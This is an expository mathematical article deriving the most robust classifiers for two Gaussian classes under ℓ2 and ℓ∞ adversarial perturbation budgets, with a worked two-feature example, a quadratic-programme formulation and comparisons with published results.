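# Optimal classifiers for Gaussian data under bounded ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks

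## Two Gaussian classes and an adversary with a fixed budget

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Image-recognition networks are known to be vulnerable to them. Nobody can write down the distribution that photographs come from, so it is hard to determine how well the best possible classifier would do against such examples.

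When the data come from two Gaussian distributions instead of photographs, one can write down exactly which classifier has the lowest possible error under attack. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) introduced this model to the subject in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* and used it to prove that learning a robust classifier can take many more samples than learning an accurate one. They considered the model's simplicity a strength, because if classifiers with just enough data to be accurate are vulnerable to attack even on two Gaussians, the same weakness in a neural network is much less surprising.

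### The model and its two errors

A data point consists of a label y, either +1 or −1, and a vector x of d numbers, its features. Given the label, x has a Gaussian distribution:

x | y ~ N(yμ, Σ).

The positive class has a Gaussian distribution with mean μ, and the negative class has one with mean −μ and the same covariance matrix Σ. Any two means can be written this way by shifting the coordinates so that their midpoint is the origin. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries are the covariances between features. Σ must be invertible for the formulas below. Schmidt and colleagues took Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, which makes both distributions spherical. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, allow any covariance. The two labels are equally likely in both papers, and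 also in this section except where it mentions unequal classes.

A classifier f assigns +1 or −1 to every point of the space. Its standard error is the probability that f(x) ≠ y. The adversary comes in at test time and leaves the training data alone. Knowing the classifier, the point and its true label, the adversary may add any vector δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the budget. The robust error is the probability that at least one such δ leads to a mistake:

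P( there is a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y ).

The adversary can always choose δ = 0, so a point that f already misclassifies also counts as a robust error. The robust error is therefore at least the standard error, and the two are equal at ε = 0. A classifier that always answers +1 has an error of 1/2 on both measures for any budget, because no perturbation changes its answer. A classifier is useful only if its error is below this level. Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, no classifier can have a robust error below 1/2, because the adversary can subtract yμ from every point. Both classes then have the distribution N(0, Σ), and the perturbed point carries no information about the label.

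When μ and Σ are known exactly, the standard Bayes classifier minimizes the standard error and the robust Bayes classifier minimizes the robust error. Neither definition involves training data, so any gap between the two depends only on the distributions and the budget, and more samples will not close it.

### Three ways to measure a vector

What the budget ε allows depends on how we measure the perturbation δ. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), so the perturbations within an ℓ2 budget fill a round ball of radius ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ, so the perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget fill a cube, and every feature may change by up to ε at once. For the same ε, the cube contains the ball, and its corners lie at distance ε√d from the centre. An attack with ε = 0.1 is therefore much stronger in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2 when d is in the thousands.

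Against a linear classifier, sign(w·x) with a weight vector w, all that matters about δ is how far it pushes the score w·x. The dual norm of the attack norm measures exactly this. It is the largest push available per unit of budget:

‖w‖* = max of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ = 1.

An adversary with budget ε can lower the score of a positive point by at most ε‖w‖*, where ‖·‖* is the dual of the norm that bounds the attack. Under ℓ2, the best perturbation points opposite to w and lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂, the most the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality allows, so the ℓ2 norm is its own dual. Under ℓ∞, the adversary moves each feature by the full ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), or ε‖w‖₁.

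This is enough to compute the robust error of any linear classifier. The score y(w·x), which is positive when the classifier is right, has a Gaussian distribution with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. The attack lowers it by ε‖w‖*, whichever point it starts from. Writing Φ̄(t) for the upper tail of the standard normal distribution, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, one gets

robust error of sign(w·x) = Φ̄( (w·μ − ε‖w‖*) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

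Dan and colleagues state the formula for every attack norm. With ε = 0 it gives the standard error.

The third measure belongs to the data and has nothing to do with the adversary. The Σ⁻¹-length of a vector v is

‖v‖_Σ⁻¹ = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v),

and the Σ⁻¹-length of the difference between two points is their Mahalanobis distance. It measures displacement in standard deviations. When Σ is diagonal, one divides each entry of v by the standard deviation of its feature and takes the ordinary length of the result; a general Σ needs a rotation first. The means μ and −μ are 2‖μ‖_Σ⁻¹ apart on this scale. (Readers who go to the original papers should watch the subscripts: some authors write ‖·‖_Σ for the same quantity.)

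### The best classifier when nobody attacks

Without an adversary, finding the best classifier is a textbook exercise. At each point x one compares the densities p₊(x) and p₋(x) of the two classes and picks the class with the larger one. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, writes out the calculation. The logarithm of the ratio of the densities is

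−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) + ½(x + μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x + μ) = 2μᵀΣ⁻¹x.

The terms that are quadratic in x cancel because both classes share the same Σ, and only a linear function remains. The standard Bayes classifier is therefore

sign(μᵀΣ⁻¹x),

a linear rule with weights Σ⁻¹μ. For these weights the score y(w·x) has mean μᵀΣ⁻¹μ and a variance of the same value. The mean divided by the standard deviation is then ‖μ‖_Σ⁻¹, and the standard error is Φ̄(‖μ‖_Σ⁻¹). No other property of μ and Σ affects it. If one class is more common than the other, the direction of the weights stays as it is and the threshold moves away from zero.

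Dan and colleagues introduce the problem with the standard rule written as sign(μᵀx), which omits the factor Σ⁻¹. This form is right for every μ only if Σ is a multiple of the identity, as in the spherical model of Schmidt and colleagues. For other covariances, it is right only when μ is an eigenvector of Σ. The omission doesn't affect the results of Dan and colleagues, because their general theorem gives the weights Σ⁻¹μ when ε = 0.

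### A running example with two features

For example, with μ = (2, 0.5) and Σ = diag(1, 0.04), the first feature has mean ±2 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean ±0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. The second feature's class means are much closer together, but they lie 2.5 standard deviations from zero, compared with 2 for the first, so the second feature is the better predictor.

The standard Bayes classifier therefore gives more weight to the second coordinate, with weights Σ⁻¹μ = (2/1, 0.5/0.04) = (2, 12.5). The Σ⁻¹-length of μ is √(4 + 6.25) ≈ 3.20, so the error rate without an attack is Φ̄(3.20), about 0.07%, or roughly one mistake in 1,500 points. Using μ = (2, 0.5) as the weights instead would raise the error rate to 1.7%, about 25 times as high.

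Now let the adversary in. A positive point at the class mean has a score of 2 × 2 + 12.5 × 0.5 = 10.25, of which the second feature supplies 6.25. Shifting that feature by 0.5 wipes out its contribution, and shifting it by 1 turns the typical value of one class into the typical value of the other. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 0.81, pointing against the weights, is enough to carry the mean of the positive class across the decision boundary. A classifier that used only the first feature would withstand anything shorter than 2. With a budget of ε = 0.5, the formula for linear classifiers gives these errors:

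| Weights | Standard error | Robust error, ℓ2 | Robust error, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 12.5), standard Bayes | 0.07% | 11.0% | 17.4% |
| (2, 0.5), the mean itself | 1.7% | 5.4% | 6.7% |
| (1, 0), first feature only | 2.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The classifier with by far the lowest standard error has the highest robust error of the three under either norm. The second feature predicts well because its variance is small, but the adversary needs no extra budget to shift it. A shift of 0.5 has the same size under the attack norm in either feature, but it is half a standard deviation in the first and two and a half in the second. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) trace the existence of useful but fragile features to this mismatch between the attack norm and the norm that describes the spread of the data. If the attack ball has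 the same shape as the data clouds, the standard Bayes classifier stays optimal at every budget below the one that cancels μ.

The table compares three hand-picked linear rules. It does not show which weights are best or whether a nonlinear rule could beat every linear one.

### Why the robust problem does not split into points

The textbook calculation can minimise the standard error separately at each point x because the error is an integral over points, and the label chosen at x affects only the integrand at x. Under attack, the labels can no longer be chosen separately. A positive point at x is robustly classified only if the classifier outputs +1 on the whole ball of radius ε around x, so the label at any one location affects whether every data point within ε of it is robustly classified.

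Changing a classifier's answer at a single point can raise its robust error without affecting its standard error. With only the first feature of the running example, the classes are N(2, 1) and N(−2, 1). The classifier that answers +1 whenever x > 0 has a standard error of 2.3% and a robust error of 6.7% at ε = 0.5. Changing its answer to −1 at x = 2 leaves the standard error the same, since a single point has probability zero. But the adversary can now move every example from the positive class between 1.5 and 2.5 to that point. These examples make up 38% of the positive class, so the robust error rises to about 26%. Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, observes more generally that two classifiers that differ only on a set of probability zero have the same standard error but can have different robust errors.

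Each class has an error set, which contains the points where the classifier gives the wrong answer for that class. The standard error is the sum of these sets' probabilities, each computed under its own class and weighted by class size. The robust error is the same sum after each set is enlarged by ε in every direction. The effect of enlarging a set depends on its shape as well as its size. A thin strip or a scattering of isolated points has almost no probability, but enlarging it can produce a large set. A good robust classifier therefore needs error sets that have low probability and a shape that adds little probability when enlarged. The densities at individual points are not enough to determine such sets.

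Frank's treatment of the one-dimensional case shows what takes the place of the pointwise comparison. At a standard boundary between −1 on the left and +1 on the right, the two densities (each weighted by its class size) are equal, p₊(a) = p₋(a). Under attack, if the boundary points lie more than 2ε apart and the densities are continuous, the condition at such a boundary becomes

p₊(a + ε) = p₋(a − ε),

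which compares densities at two locations a distance of 2ε apart. For the classes N(2, 1) and N(−2, 1) the point a = 0 satisfies both equations, by symmetry. The condition is only a necessary one, though. It supplies candidates, and one still has to compare the robust errors of the candidates as wholes.

Choosing the likeliest class at each point does not always minimize robust error. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three classes on a line, where the outer two make up 35% each and the middle one 30%. The middle class is the likeliest at x = 0, so the standard Bayes classifier assigns it an interval. But never predicting the middle class gives a lower robust error, because an interval has two edges that the adversary can exploit.

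For two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and equal class sizes, Bhagoji and colleagues showed that a linear classifier has the lowest robust error of all classifiers. This holds for every covariance and for every attack set that is closed, convex, symmetric about the origin and spans the space, including the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls. Their proof compares classifiers with ways of pairing points from the two classes that an adversary can make look alike. Dan and colleagues restated the solution in a shorter form and studied how fast one can learn it from data. Dobriban and colleagues studied classes of unequal size, for spherical Gaussians under ℓ2 attack. Their proof instead uses the theorem that, among all sets with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space (the region on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when one adds every point within distance ε.

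## Reducing the problem to one quadratic programme

By the formula for linear classifiers, sign(w·x) has a robust error of Φ̄(m(w)), where

m(w) = (w·μ − ε‖w‖*) / √(wᵀΣw)

is the robust margin of w. Since Φ̄ is a decreasing function, the best weights are those with the largest robust margin. Multiplying w by a positive number changes neither the margin nor the classifier, so only the direction of w matters.

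Maximising m(w) finds the best linear classifier, but a nonlinear classifier might do better. Ruling that out requires a lower bound on robust error that holds for every classifier, and a linear classifier that attains it. Dan and colleagues obtain the bound from an adversary much weaker than the real one.

### An adversary who shifts each class as a whole

Suppose the adversary picks a single vector z with ‖z‖ ≤ ε in advance, subtracts it from every positive point and adds it to every negative point. Both moves are within the budget because −z has the same norm as z. This adversary uses each point's label but ignores its position and the classifier. Shifting a distribution by a constant doesn't change its covariance, so the positive points now have the distribution N(μ − z, Σ) and the negative points N(−(μ − z), Σ). This is a classification problem of the same kind, with μ − z in place of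 μ and no adversary.

Take any classifier f, linear or not. If f misclassifies a point after the shift, then some perturbation within the budget makes f wrong on that point, and the point counts towards the robust error. The robust error of f is therefore at least its standard error on the shifted classes. That error in turn cannot be lower than the error of the standard Bayes classifier for means ±(μ − z). Together these give

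robust error of f ≥ standard error of f for means ±(μ − z) ≥ Φ̄(‖μ − z‖_Σ⁻¹).

This holds for every classifier and every shift within the budget. The first inequality holds for any two distributions. The second needs the Gaussian model, in which the shifted classes are still Gaussians with a shared covariance and their lowest standard error has an explicit formula.

With z = 0, the bound is just the standard Bayes error. The highest bound comes from the shift that brings the two means closest together:

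z* = argmin over ‖z‖ ≤ ε of (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z).

This is the quadratic programme, which minimises a quadratic function over a convex set. Its solution z* is the worst shift, and μ − z* is the effective mean. The point z* is the point of the budget ball nearest to μ, with distance measured by Σ⁻¹. It is unique because Σ⁻¹ is positive definite, which makes the function strictly convex. If ε ≥ ‖μ‖, the ball contains μ, so z* = μ and the bound is Φ̄(0) = 1/2. For any smaller budget, z* lies on the surface of the ball, so ‖z*‖ = ε.

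Under ℓ∞ the constraint is a pair of linear inequalities, −ε ≤ zᵢ ≤ ε, for each feature, so the problem is a quadratic programme in the strict sense. Under ℓ2 the constraint, like the objective, is quadratic. Standard convex solvers can solve both.

### A linear classifier that reaches the bound

The natural candidate is the standard Bayes classifier for the shifted classes, which has the weights

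w* = Σ⁻¹(μ − z*).

If the adversary only applied the shift z*, the error of this classifier would be exactly Φ̄(‖μ − z*‖_Σ⁻¹). But the adversary knows the classifier and may choose any perturbation in the ball, so the proof must show that no perturbation raises the error more than z* does.

Subtracting z* from a positive point lowers its score by w*·z*, while the largest drop that any perturbation can cause is ε‖w*‖*. The two have to be equal, and this follows from the fact that z* solves the quadratic programme. Let z be any other vector in the ball. The ball is convex, so it contains the whole segment from z* to z, and a small step along this segment cannot make the quadratic function smaller. The gradient of the function at z* is −2Σ⁻¹(μ − z*), or −2w*. Therefore

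−2w*·(z − z*) ≥ 0, which means w*·z ≤ w*·z*.

No vector in the ball has a larger product with w* than z* does. By the definition of the dual norm, the largest such product is ε‖w*‖*, so w*·z* = ε‖w*‖*. (Readers who check this step in Dan and colleagues will find the gradient condition with its inequality reversed; the line that follows it is correct.)

The robust margin of w* is now easy to work out. Its numerator is

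w*·μ − ε‖w*‖* = w*·(μ − z*) = (μ − z*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z*),

and the variance w*ᵀΣw* has the same value. Dividing by the square root of the variance leaves ‖μ − z*‖_Σ⁻¹. The robust error of this linear classifier is therefore equal to the lower bound for all classifiers. For ε < ‖μ‖, the robust Bayes classifier is

sign( (μ − z*)ᵀΣ⁻¹x ), with robust error Φ̄(‖μ − z*‖_Σ⁻¹).

Bhagoji and colleagues use the same shift in their proof to pair up points from the two classes.

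An adversary who commits to one shift in advance therefore raises the error of the robust Bayes classifier as much as one who sees every point and knows the classifier. The extra knowledge does help against other classifiers. In the running example, with μ = (2, 0.5), Σ = diag(1, 0.04) and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the fixed shift z* raises the error of the standard Bayes classifier from 0.07% to 7.6%, but an adversary who knows the weights can raise it to 11.0%.

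The proof also shows that the optimum is essentially unique. A classifier that minimises robust error must also minimise standard error on the shifted classes, because otherwise the chain of inequalities would put its robust error above the minimum. When ε < ‖μ‖, the shifted classes have only one standard Bayes classifier, up to changes on a set of probability zero, so every optimal robust classifier agrees with sign(w*·x) outside such a set. Kumano similarly notes that the optimal direction for linear rules under ℓ2 attack is unique up to positive scaling.

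### The running example solved

The quadratic programme shows how far the three hand-picked rules of the running example are from the optimum at ε = 0.5.

Under ℓ∞, the programme can be solved by hand because Σ is diagonal and the constraint applies to each coordinate separately. The adversary moves each coordinate of the mean as close to zero as the budget allows, which gives z* = (0.5, 0.5) and an effective mean of (1.5, 0). The best weights are therefore (1.5, 0), which use only the first feature, and their robust error is Φ̄(1.5), or 6.7%. So the classifier that ignored the second feature was optimal, and no boundary of any shape has a lower robust error. The error for the weights (2, 0.5) is only about 0.02 percentage points higher and also rounds to 6.7%.

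Under ℓ2 none of the three hand-picked rules was optimal. A numerical solution gives z* ≈ (0.29, 0.41), an effective mean of about (1.71, 0.09) and weights of about (1.71, 2.37). Its robust error is 3.8%, compared with 5.4% for the best of the three. The shift removes four fifths of the second feature's mean, but the feature keeps a fairly large weight because the remainder is still almost half of its standard deviation.

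### The same proof with unequal class sizes

Equal class sizes entered the argument only through the value of the lowest standard error after the shift. Let π be the share of the positive class. The shifted classes keep their shares, and comparing their densities, weighted by class size, gives the rule

sign( (μ − z*)ᵀΣ⁻¹x − q/2 ), where q = ln((1 − π)/π).

The shift argument shows as before that no classifier can have a robust error below the standard error of this rule on the shifted classes. The rule also reaches the bound. The adversary can lower the score of a positive point, or raise that of a negative point, by at most ε‖w*‖*, whatever the threshold is, and the worst shift does exactly this. Writing r for ‖μ − z*‖_Σ⁻¹, the lowest robust error for ε < ‖μ‖ is

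π Φ̄(r − q/(2r)) + (1 − π) Φ̄(r + q/(2r)).

When the classes are equally likely, q is zero and the expression reduces to Φ̄(r). Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, the weights are zero and the prediction depends only on the threshold, so the best classifier always predicts the more likely class.

This result matches one that Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) prove in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*. They write the classifier as sign(w·x + w₀) with w₀ = ½ ln(π₊/π₋), where π₊ and π₋ are the shares of the two classes. Since π₊ = π and π₋ = 1 − π, their w₀ is −q/2. They state the result only for ℓ∞ and derive the equality w*·z* = ε‖w*‖₁ coordinate by coordinate, by showing that wherever w* has a nonzero entry, z* has an entry of size ε with the same sign. The gradient argument gives the corresponding equality for every norm, so the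 restriction to ℓ∞ is unnecessary.

For spherical Gaussians with unit variance under ℓ2 attack, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the rule that Dobriban and colleagues had derived by another route:

sign( (1 − ε/‖μ‖₂) μ·x − q/2 ), for ε < ‖μ‖₂.

The general formula gives the same rule, since the worst shift is then the vector of length ε in the direction of μ. The threshold q/2 doesn't depend on ε, but the weights on x shrink as ε grows, so the boundary moves further towards the smaller class.

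### The dual problem, stated in terms of the weights

The quadratic programme looks for a shift and obtains the weights from it. One can also look for the weights directly, by solving

minimise over w: ½wᵀΣw − μᵀw + ε‖w‖*.

We can see why this minimises the robust error by writing w = t·u, where t ≥ 0 is a length and u is a direction with uᵀΣu = 1. The objective becomes ½t² − t·m(u), where m(u) is the robust margin. If m(u) is positive, the best length is t = m(u), which gives an objective of −½m(u)². The direction with the largest robust margin therefore gives the lowest value. The objective is easier to handle than the ratio m(w) because it is convex and has a single minimiser.

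The link with the worst shift comes from the definition of the dual norm. The term ε‖w‖* is the largest value of w·z over ‖z‖ ≤ ε, so the problem is to find

min over w, max over ‖z‖ ≤ ε, of ½wᵀΣw − (μ − z)·w.

This function is convex in w and linear in z, and z ranges over a closed, bounded and convex set, so a minimax theorem lets one swap the minimum and the maximum. For a fixed z, the minimum over w is at w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z), where the function equals −½‖μ − z‖²_Σ⁻¹. Maximising this value over z means minimising the distance ‖μ − z‖_Σ⁻¹, which is the same quadratic programme. Both problems therefore give the weights w* = Σ⁻¹(μ − z*).

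Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues use this kind of swap to find their classifier. They require √(wᵀΣw) ≤ 1 instead of adding the term ½wᵀΣw, which changes the length of the solution but not its direction. Bhagoji and colleagues derive the same constrained problem as the Lagrangian dual of their programme for the shift.

Without the last term, the minimiser would be Σ⁻¹μ, the weights of the standard Bayes classifier. The last term penalises weights by how far they let the adversary lower the score. This penalty is the norm of w, whereas ridge regression penalises the square of the ℓ2 norm. A squared norm is almost flat near w = 0, so a squared penalty shrinks the weights without ever making all of them zero. The norm has a kink at w = 0, so the minimiser is exactly zero when ε ≥ ‖μ‖.

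A squared penalty can still produce the optimal classifier under ℓ2 attack if its coefficient is chosen correctly. Kumano uses the penalty (τ/2)‖w‖₂², where the ridge parameter τ depends on μ and Σ as well as ε. Replacing ε‖w‖₂ with ε‖w‖₂² generally gives a different classifier with a higher robust error.

### The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

With equal class sizes, the lowest robust error depends on μ, Σ, the attack norm and the budget only through the length of the effective mean. Dan and colleagues turn this length into a measure of difficulty, the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio:

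AdvSNR = 2‖μ − z*‖_Σ⁻¹, so that the lowest robust error is Φ̄(AdvSNR/2).

The factor 2 makes the AdvSNR the Mahalanobis distance between the two class means after the worst shift. With ε = 0 it becomes 2‖μ‖_Σ⁻¹, the usual signal-to-noise ratio of two Gaussian classes. In the running example, it is 6.40 without an attack and falls at ε = 0.5 to 3.54 under ℓ2 and 3.00 under ℓ∞.

Some papers omit the factor of 2 in the AdvSNR. Bhagoji and colleagues state their results in terms of α*, which is half the AdvSNR, and *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification* (2019) uses the ratio ‖μ‖₂/σ for spherical classes. Mixing the conventions makes the argument of Φ̄ wrong by a factor of two, which can change an error rate by orders of magnitude. For example, Φ̄(3) is about 0.13%, while Φ̄(6) is about one in a billion.

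One might hope that classes far apart by the standard ratio are also easy to separate under attack. An example by Dan and colleagues shows that this can fail completely. They take Σ = I and an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 6/√d, and compare two means:

μ₁ = (6/√d)·(1, 1, …, 1) and μ₂ = (6, 0, …, 0).

Both have a Σ⁻¹-length of 6, so the standard signal-to-noise ratio is 12 in each case and the standard Bayes error is Φ̄(6), about 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. For μ₁, every coordinate of the mean is exactly as large as the budget. The adversary can cancel all of them at once, the effective mean is zero, and no classifier has a robust error below 1/2. For μ₂ the adversary can only shorten the first coordinate from 6 to 6 − 6/√d, since the others are already zero. The lowest robust error is then Φ̄(6 − 6/√d), which is 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ for d = 100 and 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ for d = 10,000. As d grows it approaches Φ̄(6). (Dan and colleagues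 give the value of Φ̄(6) as roughly 10⁻⁸, which is about ten times too high.)

So two problems that are equally easy without an adversary can differ greatly under an ℓ∞ attack, with near-perfect classification still possible on one and nothing better than a coin toss on the other. The difference comes from how the signal is spread over the features. An ℓ∞ adversary can change every feature by the full ε, so it can remove a signal made of many small contributions. An ℓ2 adversary with the same ε would shorten either mean by exactly ε, so the two problems would stay equally hard.

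### When the adversary's ball has the shape of the data

The ℓ2 attack on spherical classes is an instance of a more general case, in which the budget ball has the same shape as the data clouds. Suppose that the attack norm is ‖·‖_Σ⁻¹ itself, so that the adversary's budget counts standard deviations of the data. By the triangle inequality, ‖μ − z‖_Σ⁻¹ cannot be less than ‖μ‖_Σ⁻¹ − ε for any z within the budget. The shift that reaches this value points straight along μ:

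z* = ε μ/‖μ‖_Σ⁻¹, which leaves the effective mean (1 − ε/‖μ‖_Σ⁻¹) μ.

The weights are then a positive multiple of Σ⁻¹μ at every budget below ‖μ‖_Σ⁻¹, so the standard Bayes classifier is still the best choice, although the adversary raises the lowest possible error from Φ̄(‖μ‖_Σ⁻¹) to Φ̄(‖μ‖_Σ⁻¹ − ε). In the notation used here, Bhagoji and colleagues give the shift in this case as εμ and the effective mean as (‖μ‖_Σ⁻¹ − ε)μ. Both expressions should be divided by ‖μ‖_Σ⁻¹, because as printed they add up to μ only if ‖μ‖_Σ⁻¹ = 1. Their formula for the weights is correct.

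Under any attack norm, the adversary can shrink both means proportionally towards the origin with the shift εμ/‖μ‖, which leaves a fraction 1 − ε/‖μ‖ of the standard signal-to-noise ratio. No shift does more damage when the attack ball has the same shape as the data. Otherwise, the adversary can usually do more damage by concentrating on directions in which the data vary little. In the running example under ℓ∞ with ε = 0.5, proportional shrinking would leave an effective mean of Σ⁻¹-length 2.40 and give a lower bound of 0.8% on the robust error. The worst shift leaves a length of 1.5 and gives the true minimum robust error of 6.7%. Bhagoji and colleagues observe that the length left by the worst shift is a convex function of ε, so each further increase in ε reduces it by no more than an equal earlier increase did.

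The standard Bayes classifier can survive a mismatch of shapes if μ happens to lie in a favourable direction. For its weights to remain optimal, the worst shift must be proportional to μ, and the gradient condition shows that this happens exactly when

μᵀΣ⁻¹μ = ‖μ‖ · ‖Σ⁻¹μ‖*.

Because the budget does not appear in this equation, the standard Bayes classifier for given μ, Σ and attack norm has the lowest robust error either at every budget below ‖μ‖ or only at zero. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues work out the condition for ℓ∞. All features with nonzero weight must have means of the same absolute value, each with the same sign as its weight, and no other feature may have a mean larger in absolute value. They consider it inconceivable that real data would have such symmetry when Σ is diagonal.

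## The ℓ2 attack: adding a constant to the covariance

When the budget limits the ordinary length of the perturbation, the quadratic programme has a solution that is explicit except for one number. For 0 < ε < ‖μ‖₂, the robust Bayes classifier has the weights

w* = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where the ridge parameter τ is the only positive number that satisfies

τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε.

The standard Bayes classifier has weights Σ⁻¹μ, so the attack changes the best classifier only by adding τ to every eigenvalue of Σ. Kumano uses the formula to study what transformers can learn from examples in their prompt, but writes the budget as ε√d, so Kumano's ε equals the ε here divided by √d.

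### From the quadratic programme to τ

The worst shift z* minimises (μ − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ − z) and lies on the surface of the budget ball, so the constraint is zᵀz = ε². At the solution the gradients of the objective and the constraint must be parallel. With a Lagrange multiplier κ ≥ 0 this condition is

−2Σ⁻¹(μ − z*) + 2κz* = 0, which means w* = κz*.

The worst shift is therefore parallel to the weights, like the best ℓ2 perturbation against any linear classifier. The multiplier κ cannot be zero, because w* would then be zero. Setting τ = 1/κ gives z* = τw*. By the definition of w*, Σw* = μ − z*, and substituting τw* for z* gives (Σ + τI)w* = μ. The equation for τ is the condition that z* has length ε. Because the programme is convex, any z that meets these conditions solves it.

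### Why there is exactly one τ, and how to find it

It is not obvious that the left side of the equation rises with τ, since the vector (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ gets shorter. The eigenvectors of Σ settle the question. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues, and from here on let μᵢ be the component of μ along the i-th eigenvector. (If Σ is diagonal, the eigenvectors are the features themselves and λᵢ is the variance of feature i.) The square of the left side is

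μ₁²·(τ/(λ₁ + τ))² + … + μ_d²·(τ/(λ_d + τ))².

Each fraction τ/(λᵢ + τ) is 0 at τ = 0 and increases towards 1 as τ grows. At least one μᵢ is nonzero, so the left side increases continuously from 0 towards ‖μ‖₂ and equals each budget in between at exactly one τ.

Bisection therefore works, and it needs only a starting interval. Since every fraction lies between the one for the largest eigenvalue and the one for the smallest, the solution satisfies

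ελ_min/(‖μ‖₂ − ε) ≤ τ ≤ ελ_max/(‖μ‖₂ − ε).

In the running example, with μ = (2, 0.5), Σ = diag(1, 0.04) and ε = 0.5, these bounds are 0.013 and 0.320. At the midpoint, 0.1665, the left side is 0.494, which is slightly too small, so the solution lies in the upper half. A few more steps give τ ≈ 0.171 and the same weights as the earlier numerical solution, (1.71, 2.37). After one eigendecomposition of Σ, each step requires only a sum over d terms, so the method stays fast with thousands of features.

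### What τ does to each direction

In the eigenvector basis, the attack changes each weight from

μᵢ/λᵢ to μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ).

The standard Bayes classifier multiplies each component of the mean by 1/λᵢ, which grows without limit as the variance λᵢ goes to zero. Adding τ to the variance changes this factor to 1/(λᵢ + τ), which stays below 1/τ. A direction whose variance is much larger than τ keeps nearly the same weight, while one whose variance is much smaller gets about the weight it would have if its variance were τ. Every direction with a nonzero mean keeps some weight, however large the budget.

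The worst shift takes the fraction τ/(λᵢ + τ) of the mean in each direction, so it removes most of the signal where the data vary least. Half the AdvSNR is the square root of w*ᵀΣw*, which gives the lowest robust error as

Φ̄( √( λ₁μ₁²/(λ₁ + τ)² + … + λ_dμ_d²/(λ_d + τ)² ) ).

Without an attack, direction i contributes μᵢ²/λᵢ to the sum under the root. The attack multiplies this contribution by (λᵢ/(λᵢ + τ))².

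In the running example with τ = 0.2, the weights are 2/1.2 = 1.67 and 0.5/0.24 = 2.08. The weight vector has length 2.668, so the corresponding budget is 0.2 × 2.668 ≈ 0.534. The factor multiplying the first feature's mean drops only from 1 to 0.83, while the factor for the second drops from 25 to 4.2. The adversary removes a sixth of the first feature's mean and five sixths of the second's. The attack reduces the second feature's contribution to the sum under the square root from 6.25 out of 10.25 to 0.17 out of 2.95.

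The lowest robust error at this budget is Φ̄(1.718), or 4.3%, against 13.7% for the standard Bayes classifier. The robust classifier pays for this on unperturbed points, where its error is 0.54% instead of 0.07%. The same calculation for other values of τ gives:

| τ | Budget ε | Second weight ÷ first | Standard error of w* | Robust error of w* | Robust error of standard Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
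| 0 | 0 | 6.25 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 0.02 | 0.171 | 4.25 | 0.08% | 0.50% | 0.58% |
| 0.2 | 0.534 | 1.25 | 0.54% | 4.3% | 13.7% |
| 1 | 1.110 | 0.48 | 1.3% | 15.8% | 88.2% |

In the last row, the standard Bayes classifier does much worse than always predicting the same class, because the attack budget is large enough to move the class means well past the classifier's decision boundary.

In this example, a moderate error in τ has little effect on the robust error because the robust margin is flat near its maximum. At ε = 0.534, using τ = 0.1 instead of 0.2 raises the robust error from 4.3% to 4.6%, and using τ = 0.4 raises it to 4.5%.

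### Very small and very large budgets

As ε goes to zero, τ shrinks roughly as ε/‖Σ⁻¹μ‖₂ and the weights approach Σ⁻¹μ, so the standard Bayes classifier is almost optimal for small ε. The attack lowers the margins of both the standard and the optimal classifier in proportion to ε, but the difference between their robust margins is proportional to ε². This is why the two robust errors in the second row of the table are so close.

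As ε approaches ‖μ‖₂, τ grows without limit. The differences between the eigenvalues become negligible compared with τ, so w* is approximately μ/τ and the classifier tends to sign(μ·x), which ignores the covariance. In the running example, ‖μ‖₂ is about 2.06, and a budget of 2 gives τ ≈ 31. The second weight is then 0.26 times the first, close to the ratio of 0.25 in μ. The choice of weights matters little in practice at this budget, because even the best classifier has a robust error of 47.5%.

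For budgets in between, the weights turn from Σ⁻¹μ towards μ. Both Σ⁻¹μ and μ were clearly worse than the optimum in the running example at ε = 0.5, so neither is a safe default.

### When the attack leaves the classifier alone

For a general attack norm, the standard Bayes classifier stays optimal exactly when μᵀΣ⁻¹μ = ‖μ‖·‖Σ⁻¹μ‖*. Under ℓ2, both norms on the right are Euclidean, so the condition is equality in the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for μ and Σ⁻¹μ. Equality holds only if one vector is a positive multiple of the other, which means that μ is an eigenvector of Σ.

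If μ is an eigenvector of Σ, with Σμ = λμ, then w* = μ/(λ + τ), which has the direction of μ for every τ. In this case τ = ελ/(‖μ‖₂ − ε), and the lowest robust error is Φ̄((‖μ‖₂ − ε)/√λ). If μ has components along eigenvectors with different eigenvalues, changing τ changes the relative weights of those components in w*, and so changes its direction.

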